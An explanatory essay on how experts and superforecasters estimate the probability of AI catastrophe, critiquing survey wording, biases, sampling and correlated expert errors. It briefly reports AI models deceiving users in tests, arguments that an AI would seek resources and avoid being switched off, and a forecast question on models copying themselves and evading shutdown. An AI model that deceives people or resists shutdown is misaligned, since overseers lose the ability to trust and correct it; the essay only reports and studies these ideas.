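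The researchers then used the method in the summer of 2020 with two teams of a dozen strong forecasters, who estimated how many Americans would die of Covid and how far each of 13 policies would reduce the toll. The teams had no contact, but they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the low place of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to the forecasters' favourite single measure, a three-week stay-at-home order, though the version they considered was stricter than most real ones.

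The forecasts of total deaths could be graded directly, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the United States reported just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but the country had reported almost 317,000 by the end of September. The two teams had agreed about policies but still misjudged the epidemic. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though the average difference was only about 15%.

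Narayanan and Kapoor doubt two assumptions behind the method. The first is that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth. Karger and colleagues build this into their mathematical model, where each forecaster's information is centred on the right answer and effort only makes it more precise. If everyone's information is wrong in the same direction, more effort will make them agree more closely on the wrong number. There may also be little evidence about extinction from AI to find, however hard forecasters work.

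The other assumption is that forecasters have no easier way to guess what the others will say. This was reasonable in 2022, but the XPT's medians are now public. Anyone entering a repeat of the tournament could start from them, adjust a little for the news, and probably score well. The forecasts might then converge even if nobody had learned anything about the risk.

Karger and colleagues, who include some of the method's inventors, acknowledge that its gains in forecasting existential risk may be small and limited to the next one to five years. They argue that it would still be worth using because even a small improvement could save an enormous number of lives.

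### Earlier events and practice with small numbers

Forecasters can also be tested on events that would come before a catastrophe. Hadshar describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

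Suppose the worried camp gives some warning event a 40% chance by 2030 and the sceptics give it 4%. If it happens, the evidence favours the worried camp by 10 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the sceptics by only 1.6 to 1. A single question can therefore provide strong evidence, but only if the camps disagree about how likely the warning event is. If both give it 40% and disagree about what would follow, the outcome won't show which camp is right about the catastrophe.

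Scoring each step separately can also expose errors that cancel out in the final number. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, imagine two people in 1997 forecasting whether North Korea will have nuclear weapons within ten years. One gives the regime a 20% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 90% chance of getting the bomb. The other reverses the two probabilities, so both arrive at 18%. The regime survived and tested a bomb in 2006, so the first person had misjudged its survival and the second its weapons programme, but their final forecasts would have received the same score.

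Training can correct arithmetic mistakes in forecasts without waiting for an event to occur. If a risk is 1% a year and the years are independent, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Some people add up the yearly risks and get 100%, and others average them and stay at 1%. Tetlock and colleagues found that real forecasts over 10 and 25 years were closer to the correct formula than to simple addition. But most people who put the risk at 10% or more for the first five years raised their forecasts too little for the longer periods.

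A trainer could also use lotteries or deaths from lightning, whose frequencies are well known, to check whether someone can tell one in ten thousand from one in ten million. According to Tetlock and colleagues, training improves accuracy on short-range questions by about 8% to 12%. The Forecasting Research Institute is working on better methods for low-probability forecasts. Practice with known frequencies should make an expert's 0.01% mean more than "very unlikely", but it can't show whether an AI system would try to escape human control.

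### Does skill carry over to the long run?

The XPT's organisers hoped that accuracy on short-run questions would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but so far it hasn't. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100, and none was statistically significant.

This means only that following the accurate forecasters wouldn't favour either the worried or the sceptical side. Short-run skill could still be useful in the long run. With only 38 questions, luck also affects who counts as accurate, which would hide a weak relationship. The next group of questions resolves in 2030 and will show whether people who did well over three years also do well over eight.

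Old forecasts might provide a longer record, but many are too vague to grade. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that has reviewed forecasts looking at least ten years ahead, says these are often vaguer than short-range forecasts.

Tetlock and colleagues have some of the few long-range forecasts that are precise enough. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. The table shows the average probabilities for the 25-year forecasts.

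| Subject and forecasters | Changes that happened | Changes that didn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 72% | 9% |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 52% | 13% |
| Borders, specialists | 37% | 14% |
| Borders, others | 41% | 14% |

The nuclear specialists did clearly better than the other forecasters, most of whom were also well informed about world politics. They also beat a rule that always predicted no change, and even one that used the true frequency of change over the period, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists in border disputes did no better than the other forecasters, though both groups beat the simple rules.

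The nuclear specialists were also almost as accurate over 25 years as over five. One measure of accuracy is how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a country that went nuclear than to one that didn't. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), a reply to commentators, reports that the specialists did this 98% of the time in their five-year forecasts and 97% in their 25-year ones. The other forecasters' accuracy fell from 93% to 89%, and accuracy on borders fell from 86% to 75%.

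Tetlock and colleagues adopt an explanation from Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators. A country needs certain technology, money and motives to build a bomb, and a specialist can learn what they are and look for them. Borders change for many different reasons, and knowing why Sudan might split is little help in forecasting Ukraine's borders. If this is right, expertise should help more with forecasting AI harms that require identifiable steps, such as an attack with a biological weapon, than with forecasting a loss of control, where experts don't agree on what the steps would be.

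This evidence is encouraging but limited. Only three countries on the list, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers. In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues calculate that acting whenever a specialist gave at least a 30% chance of a change would have caught 82% of the changes within five years, with false alarms in only 4% of the other cases. But Pakistan was the only country that changed within five years of a forecast, so the 82% means that nine of 11 specialists gave Pakistan at least a 30% chance.

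The study also provides little evidence about forecasts of very small probabilities. Participants could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and the researchers told them to round down to zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. The researchers had also deliberately chosen subjects where between 5% and 25% of cases would change over 25 years. They say their questions were fairly easy and covered a calm period of history.

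In 1997, proliferation specialists and other forecasters estimated the chance of a much rarer event, the use of nuclear weapons in combat. The specialists gave it an average chance of 5% within ten years, and the others 13%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. Over a hundred years, the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%, so the specialists' better record doesn't help anyone choose between the two long-range forecasts.

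Tetlock and colleagues calculated that a single nuclear war by 2007 would have reversed the ranking for the 10- and 25-year forecasts, giving the specialists a logarithmic score of 3.21 and the others 2.63 (lower is better). They recommend the logarithmic score for dangers like this because it gives forecasters as strong a reason as everyone else has to avoid missing a catastrophe. But the score still depends only on what happened. If the true risk of nuclear war had been 5% a year, there would still have been a 28% chance of no war in those 25 years, and the specialists would then have earned the same good scores.

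## How much do the question and the sample shape the answer?

A survey published in June 2026 produced far higher estimates of AI catastrophe than LEAP did. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to cyberattacks. For 18 of the 24, the experts' average answer was at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. LEAP's medians for 2030 were 0.08% with slow AI progress and 1% with rapid progress.

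### How the survey worked

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see what the others said, and answer again. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a review of 13 studies that used this method, which is common in research on AI's future. The first round was in September 2025. In October and November, the experts saw charts of the group's answers and other people's reasons, and could revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Each rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that nobody can explain.

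For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
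| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

A loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level. The researchers raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already cost more than that every year, and the change left a gap between levels.

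The thresholds within a row also differ in severity. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which makes a million deaths at least a hundred times worse than a $100 billion loss. An expert could therefore give a high probability of "catastrophe" while thinking mainly of financial losses.

Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that small changes to the scale could move a risk above or below 10%. They also warn against combining the 18 risks. The categories overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under both "weapons" and "dangerous capabilities", and one disaster could set off another. Treating the risks as independent, with a 10% chance each, would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe.

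### Why the two surveys disagree

| | Delphi study | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a catastrophe | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion of losses, or comparable harm to things like democracy or privacy | Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years |
| Assumption | Nobody takes extra measures against AI risks | AI progress is slow, or it is rapid |
| Figure reported | Mean | Median |
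| Form of the answer | 100 points spread over five levels | The probability of one defined event |

These differences are clear from the two surveys' published methods, but one can only infer how much each matters, because nobody has randomly assigned experts to one set of questions or the other.

The definition of a disaster probably matters most. Saeri and colleagues cite it as one reason the XPT, which used the same threshold as LEAP, produced lower estimates than theirs. That threshold, over 800 million deaths, is about 800 times the Delphi study's. If the frequency of disasters is inversely proportional to their size, a 21.5% chance of a million deaths implies about a 0.03% chance of 800 million. If it is inversely proportional to the square root of their size, the chance is about 0.8%. LEAP's two medians are close to this range, so the difference in thresholds alone could explain the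 gap. The two surveys may therefore contradict each other less than they seem to, although this doesn't show that either is right.

The Delphi study also counted harm that builds up gradually. One expert doubted that practical measures could keep the losses from AI discrimination below $20 billion a year. Over five years, losses at that rate would reach $100 billion, which is a catastrophe on this scale even without any single disaster. Another expert asked whether to count all the harm an AI system does, or only the harm beyond what would happen without it. For example, some patients might miss out on a kidney transplant because of a flawed medical formula, but the alternative might be an expensive test that their insurance doesn't cover.

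LEAP's question about a smaller disaster, with a threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, is a closer comparison. Its experts' answers imply about a 15% chance by 2031, which is much nearer to the Delphi figures. Some disagreement remains, because the 15% covers AI disasters of every kind, while the Delphi figure of 21.5% covers only one of 24 risks.

The Delphi figures are also higher because they are means, and a few very high answers raise a mean but hardly affect a median. In a survey by the research group AI Impacts, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. If the Delphi answers are similarly skewed, their medians would be much lower than their means.

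### Five ways to distort a probability

The Delphi study's five levels may also have raised its figures through *partition dependence*, the tendency to spread probability too evenly over whatever categories a question offers. The psychologist Craig Fox and the decision analyst Robert Clemen demonstrated this bias in five studies in 2005. They think people start by giving each category an equal share and then adjust too little. People who knew the subject better showed less of the bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

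Someone with no idea what to expect might give each of the five levels 20%, which is close to the study's highest figures for catastrophe. The experts did more than this, since they rated some risks as much worse than others. But when they assumed that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective precautions, their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was between about 5% and 12% for each of the 24 risks. That includes the risk of mistreating AI systems, even though the scale had no category for harm to an AI and experts said they found it hard to apply. Such a narrow range for such different dangers suggests that the scale partly shaped the estimates. Splitting the top level in two for half of the experts would have tested this.

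Leaving something off a list makes it seem less likely. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people why a car might fail to start. Given a full list of causes, people attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed several causes, that figure should have risen to about 47%, but it reached only 14%. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake. People may therefore rate each AI risk as more likely when a survey names 24 of them, and overlook some when it names none.

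This is partly due to *availability*, the tendency to judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. In another study from 1978, Lichtenstein and colleagues found that Americans overestimated deaths from tornadoes and botulism and underestimated deaths from stroke and diabetes. Their estimates also covered a much narrower range than the true figures. Because of this *compression*, people overestimate rare causes even when they rank the causes roughly correctly.

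*Anchoring* can happen even when the number people have just seen is obviously irrelevant. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Forecasters of AI risk see more relevant numbers, but these can still act as anchors. The XPT's background reading on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. In the Delphi study, the charts of other people's answers could have had a similar effect, as could the survey form, which automatically filled in each expert's previous answers. An expert who moves towards the group may have learned something or may only be conforming.

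Overconfident people give ranges that are too narrow. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked business students factual questions and had them give ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answer. The right answer fell outside the range about 40% of the time, instead of the expected 2%. Researchers can't detect this problem with a survey that asks only for a single probability.

### From 5% to one in 15 million

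The Forecasting Research Institute found the largest effect of question format in a survey of college-educated members of the public, which it ran alongside the XPT. Among respondents who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, or about 750,000 times lower.

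The institute changed two things at once, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the examples and how much from the form of the answer. The lower figure isn't obviously more accurate. Asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hit the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance of one by 2100 is a little under one in a million. Such an impact might not kill everyone, but it is only one of many dangers. The safest conclusion is that most of these respondents had no stable opinion about the probability of extinction.

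It is not known whether experts would change their answers as much. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, said staff were surprised by the size of the effect but thought it had probably influenced the XPT's usual participants less. Most of the experts already had views on the subject, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

AI Impacts has defended its surveys, which ask for percentages. In its *FAQ*, lead researcher Katja Grace argues that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% but wants to write a whole number would put 0% or 1%, not 5%. Grace also points out that researchers who have thought a lot about advanced AI give estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who haven't. One would expect the first group to have come across other examples of tiny risks and lowered their estimates.

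The second argument is better. The first assumes that people start with a tiny number and then round it, but the public survey suggests that many people have no number in mind until someone asks. The same population could therefore give 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in another.

Percentages are also a poor fit for small risks. An expert who thinks in whole percentage points can't express LEAP's 0.08%. In a panel of 100 such experts, the mean would exceed 0.08% if nine gave catastrophe a 1% chance and the other 91 gave it zero.

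### Wording in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts gives different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups, which makes its surveys the best evidence of how wording affects AI experts' answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. It asked half for the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, and the other half for its probability within a given number of years. For machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first half's forecasts reached a 50% chance in 17 years and the second half's in 34, and nobody knows which version of the question gives more accurate forecasts. The first AI Impacts survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had found effects of this kind in all its prediction questions.

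The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations was larger still. In the researchers' combined forecast, the chance that machines could outperform people at every task reached 50% by 2047, but the chance that they could fully automate every occupation did not reach 50% until 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues suggest some possible reasons for the gap. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations also came after questions about specific jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have made respondents think of obstacles.

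Answers to the questions about extinction were steadier, but two of them are inconsistent. Researchers gave a median probability of 5% that "future AI advances" would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Others gave a median of 10% that humans would be unable to control advanced AI and that this would cause the same outcome. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second probability shouldn't be higher than the first. Naming a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The medians exaggerate the effect because people tend to answer in round numbers. The means were closer, at 16.2% and 19.4%, but the same pattern appeared in 2022.

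A third group estimated the chance of extinction or disempowerment within 100 years, and its median was also 5%. So the wording changed these medians by a factor of two at most, a small change compared with the one in the public survey. However, all three groups answered in percentages, so these results don't show whether researchers' estimates would change if they answered in odds.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey because it didn't specify how AI would cause extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. His objection has some merit, because two people who answer 5% may be imagining quite different events. But naming a specific cause can raise people's estimates.

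### A percentage that wasn't a probability

LEAP's organisers misreported a result from one of their own questions. Murphy and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the organisers first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After readers pointed out the error, the organisers corrected both the paper and *Introducing LEAP* to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

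Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. The expert expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens, and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. Another expert might think rapid progress is impossible but expect 26% of the panel to choose it by mistake. Both would answer 26%, so readers can't tell from that answer how likely either expert thinks rapid progress is.

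The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. If the penalty is the square of the error, the first expert should give the average, 26%. If the penalty is the size of the error, the expert should give the median, 10%. Many participants probably didn't work this out, and at least one superforecaster later admitted answering the simpler question of how likely rapid progress was.

The organisers chose the unusual wording so that the forecasts could be scored. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes. A second question asking directly for the probability would have solved the problem. The original question was only one of 18 in the report, but it matters for forecasts of catastrophe because anyone who combines LEAP's slow and rapid estimates into an overall risk needs a probability for each scenario, and could mistake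 the 23% for one.

Critics also objected to the scenarios. In the slowest one, "slow progress", AI does about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots load dishwashers in some homes. People who expected less had to choose "slow" as the nearest match. Offering this scenario as the minimum may have encouraged others to expect more.

### Who answers

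People who attend an event because they are worried about AI can give very different answers from researchers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a Harvard audience answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey before the event began. Their median answer fell in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers in that survey. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger, but they also answered more than two years later, chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and saw a slightly different question.

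Expert panels may also overrepresent people who are concerned about AI. In the XPT, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement. The Delphi study recruited some of its experts through a public form where people could nominate themselves. Its organisers also invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 20% of them completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer may be more concerned than other experts, and that having experts rate only their own specialty may increase this effect.

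AI Impacts had a clearer method. It wrote to everyone it could find who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, offered them $50, and described the subject only as the future of AI progress, but only 15% replied. About 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. If researchers with that view were 1.4 times as likely to reply as the others, the share among everyone contacted would be only about half. Women replied at about two thirds of the overall rate, so differences of this size do occur.

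In AI Impacts' survey, the median chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Few people dropped out when they reached the questions about extinction. These results make a large bias from worried volunteers much less likely, though they don't show what the 85% who didn't respond would have said. They also weaken the 5% as a forecast, because many respondents had hardly thought about the subject.

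Surveys of AI researchers may also over-represent enthusiasts, because people who expect AI to be disastrous may avoid careers in building it. About 68% of the AI Impacts respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but no one has measured how large this selection effect is.

### A better way to ask

Conservation biologists often have to estimate things such as the size of an animal population without enough data. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* credits them with important advances in getting estimates from experts. One method they developed is the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate").

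Each expert first studies the question alone and answers privately. For a quantity, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, and then says how likely the true value is to lie within that range. For the probability of an event, the expert gives a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's answers without names. The experts discuss why their answers differ, check that they understood the question the same way, and look for evidence against their own views. They don't have to agree. Each then gives a second private answer, and the facilitator combines the second answers by a stated rule.

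Each step targets a particular error. Answering privately first prevents people from anchoring on a colleague's number. Thinking about both extremes before choosing a best guess makes them consider why they might be wrong. The discussion can expose misreadings, and might have caught the confusion over LEAP's scenario question. The XPT followed a similar order but didn't use the protocol itself.

The tests so far are encouraging. In 2010, Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the four-step question on epidemiologists and ecologists. Ranges that should have contained the true value 80% of the time did so 68% of the time, so the experts were still overconfident, but much less so than Alpert and Raiffa's students. In 2018, Victoria Hemming and colleagues had 76 people in eight groups use the full protocol to forecast 14 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef. Discussion generally improved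 the estimates, and the groups' combined answers were nearly always more accurate than those of individuals.

But these questions were about ordinary quantities that researchers could soon measure. Nobody has shown that the protocol makes people better at telling a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk, and it can't correct for experts who didn't take part. For AI catastrophes, organisers could add a simple check by asking a random half of the experts for percentages and the other half for odds, and publishing both results.

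## Is agreement among experts evidence?

LEAP launched with 339 experts. Pooling their forecasts cancels only the errors they don't share, so how much more reliable their median is than one person's guess depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

### When agreement adds information

Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having an illness, and two doctors each lower that to 20% after seeing a test result. If they used different tests with unrelated errors, each result cuts the odds of illness to a quarter of what they were, from 1:1 to 1:4 and then to 1:16. The patient's chance of being ill is then about 6%, lower than either doctor's estimate. If both doctors read the same scan, the second opinion adds little and the chance is still about 20%.

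Experts who all rely on the same evidence can still be trustworthy if their theory has passed tests. Astronomers agree on the date of the next solar eclipse because they all use the same theory of orbits. If one of them is wrong, the rest probably are too. But astronomers have used that theory to predict eclipses correctly for centuries, so a date from one astronomer is as trustworthy as the same date from a hundred.

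Climate scientists have tested theory and separate lines of evidence. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C. The estimate drew on the physics of clouds and water vapour, temperature measurements since the nineteenth century, and traces of ancient climates. These sources don't all share the same errors, since a fault in old thermometers would not distort the chemistry of ocean sediments. John Cook and colleagues found in 2013 that 97% of the research abstracts that took a position on global warming accepted that people are causing it. That agreement reflects data and models that anyone can check for themselves.

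Even climate models are not fully independent, because research groups borrow each other's code and methods. In 2011 Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated that a set of 24 models was equivalent to only about eight independent ones.

Experts on AI risk have some direct evidence too, such as tests in which models deceive their users. But predicting the death of a tenth of humanity from that evidence takes a chain of arguments, and most of the panel has read the same arguments. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the XPT's experts and superforecasters largely agreed where they had good data or models, as with global warming, but disagreed about things that had never happened, such as engineered pandemics and AI catastrophes.

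### How many independent experts is a panel worth?

Suppose that each expert's error has the same variance, σ², and that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the average error of *n* experts is then σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. With *m* independent experts it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the panel's *effective sample size*:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

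For 100 experts whose errors correlate at 0.3, this is 100/(1 + 99 × 0.3), or 100/30.7, which is about 3.3.

| Experts asked | Worth if *r* = 0 | Worth if *r* = 0.1 | Worth if *r* = 0.3 | Worth if *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

However large a panel is, it is worth no more than 1/*r* independent experts, where *r* is the correlation between the experts' errors. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the effect as a constant loss of accuracy. Adding experts reduces the error from individual quirks, but not the error they share.

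The same paper finds that when a panel splits into separate camps, the best combined forecast is a weighted average of the camps' own averages. Suppose one camp has 90 members and the other has 10, with a correlation of 0.3 within each camp and none between them. The large camp is then worth 3.2 independent experts and the small one 2.7, so the large camp should get only 1.2 times the weight. Weighting by headcount would give it nine times the weight.

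Nobody has measured *r* for forecasts of AI catastrophe, so the 0.3 here is only an illustration. Measuring it would require many past cases with known outcomes. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) proves that if there is no restriction on how experts' information overlaps, the number of cases needed to learn the best way to combine their forecasts grows exponentially with the number of experts. If their information is independent given the outcome, the number of cases needed doesn't depend on how many experts there are.

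The spread of the answers doesn't reveal *r* either. A shared mistake moves everyone in the same direction, so a panel can agree closely because its members are all wrong in the same way. Similarly, a narrow confidence interval around a survey's median shows how precisely the survey measured what this kind of expert believes, not how far that belief is from the truth.

### Why experts make the same mistakes

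Shared reading is the most obvious cause of agreement among experts. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger recalls an XPT expert who took forecasts from a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. A superforecaster replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion. Ord puts the existential risk from AI over the next century at one in ten. If a dozen panelists start from that figure, their forecasts partly repeat his.

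People's opinions also influence their choice of career. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone has a reason to become an AI safety researcher, and someone who thinks the idea is silly will probably work on something else. This selection problem affects surveys, and it also makes the experts' errors more alike. In the XPT, selection may have continued after recruitment. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

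Published medians are a third cause, and a growing one, because LEAP keeps publishing more of them. Suppose ten experts privately think a risk is 1%, but each has seen a published median of 5% and moves halfway towards it. All ten answer 3%. An organiser who treats these as ten separate judgements counts the published median ten times. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) studies this situation, in which experts see some of their colleagues' forecasts before giving their own, and the person combining the forecasts sees only the final ones.

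Some of the correlation may have nothing to do with AI. XPT participants who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Karger suggests that people may differ in how fragile they think the world is. If so, an expert's estimate of AI risk partly reflects a general outlook, and the estimates of experts who share that outlook will be too high or too low together.

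### Four months of argument

If agreement can come from shared mistakes, we might learn more by having people who disagree argue. A theorem by the economist Robert Aumann suggests this could work. He proved that perfectly rational people must have the same probabilities if they start with the same prior beliefs, know each other's current probabilities, and know that everyone knows them. But *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that critics doubt how far this applies to real disputes, particularly because real people don't start with the same beliefs.

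In the XPT, participants awarded prizes for persuasion by voting for the teammates who had written the most useful comments and explanations, but few people changed their minds. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3%.

The gap therefore shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger puts little weight on this change because it was statistically significant only if one treats the forecasts as independent, and because the experts may have been responding to news that people were taking AI safety more seriously. Karger had expected more agreement and concluded that strongly held beliefs are very hard to shift.

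Karger and colleagues say the result is less puzzling if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views instead of carefully weighing all of it, especially when they wouldn't soon be embarrassed by being proved wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

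The overestimates are a fair point against the worried side, since people often assume that others share their views. The pattern of ordinary short-run forecasts and extreme long-run ones is weaker evidence, because a person who correctly expects exponential growth would also forecast this way. An exponential curve looks almost flat at the start. Karger makes a similar point about why short-run results may not separate the two groups.

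The format may also have been at fault. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the debate over too many questions (59, according to Astral Codex Ten) and wanted to concentrate on a few, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Another participant described a team of about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames, whose feedback often took more than a week to arrive. By then the participant had forgotten the reasoning behind the original forecast.

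### What divided the 22

The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with the 22-person project that Hadshar describes. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call it an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Their report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, came out in March 2024, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

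Each group had 11 members. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Members of the two groups met in pairs on video calls, usually with a moderator, and had to summarise each other's views.

A worried group and a sceptical group forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over the course of their debate, the worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them gave the public and political response to GPT-4 as the reason, so the debate itself probably changed their forecasts even less than this.

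Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. In a survey at the end, each side gave a mostly accurate account of the other's best arguments. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics left out an important argument from the worried group, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

The sceptics said that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, and that killing everyone is very hard. They saw no strong reason why an AI would want to, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments without real examples. The worried group replied that no one knows how to make a powerful AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, and that commercial pressure discourages caution. They also argued that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics'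 arguments started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group's started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 (the median sceptic put the probability at 90%, and the median worried participant at 88%). But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The table gives their median forecasts for a broader set of AI disasters, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in human well-being.

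| When the disaster happens | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| From 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| From 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The rows don't add up exactly because they are medians. The similar totals in the last row are weak evidence about the next thousand years, since no one has shown any skill at forecasting that far ahead. The agreement about AI's abilities by 2100 deserves more weight, because the organisers had picked the two groups for disagreeing. It isn't fully independent, though, because the organisers had asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this may be the most important century in history because of AI.

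One of the best questions about the years to 2030 that participants proposed as *cruxes* was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

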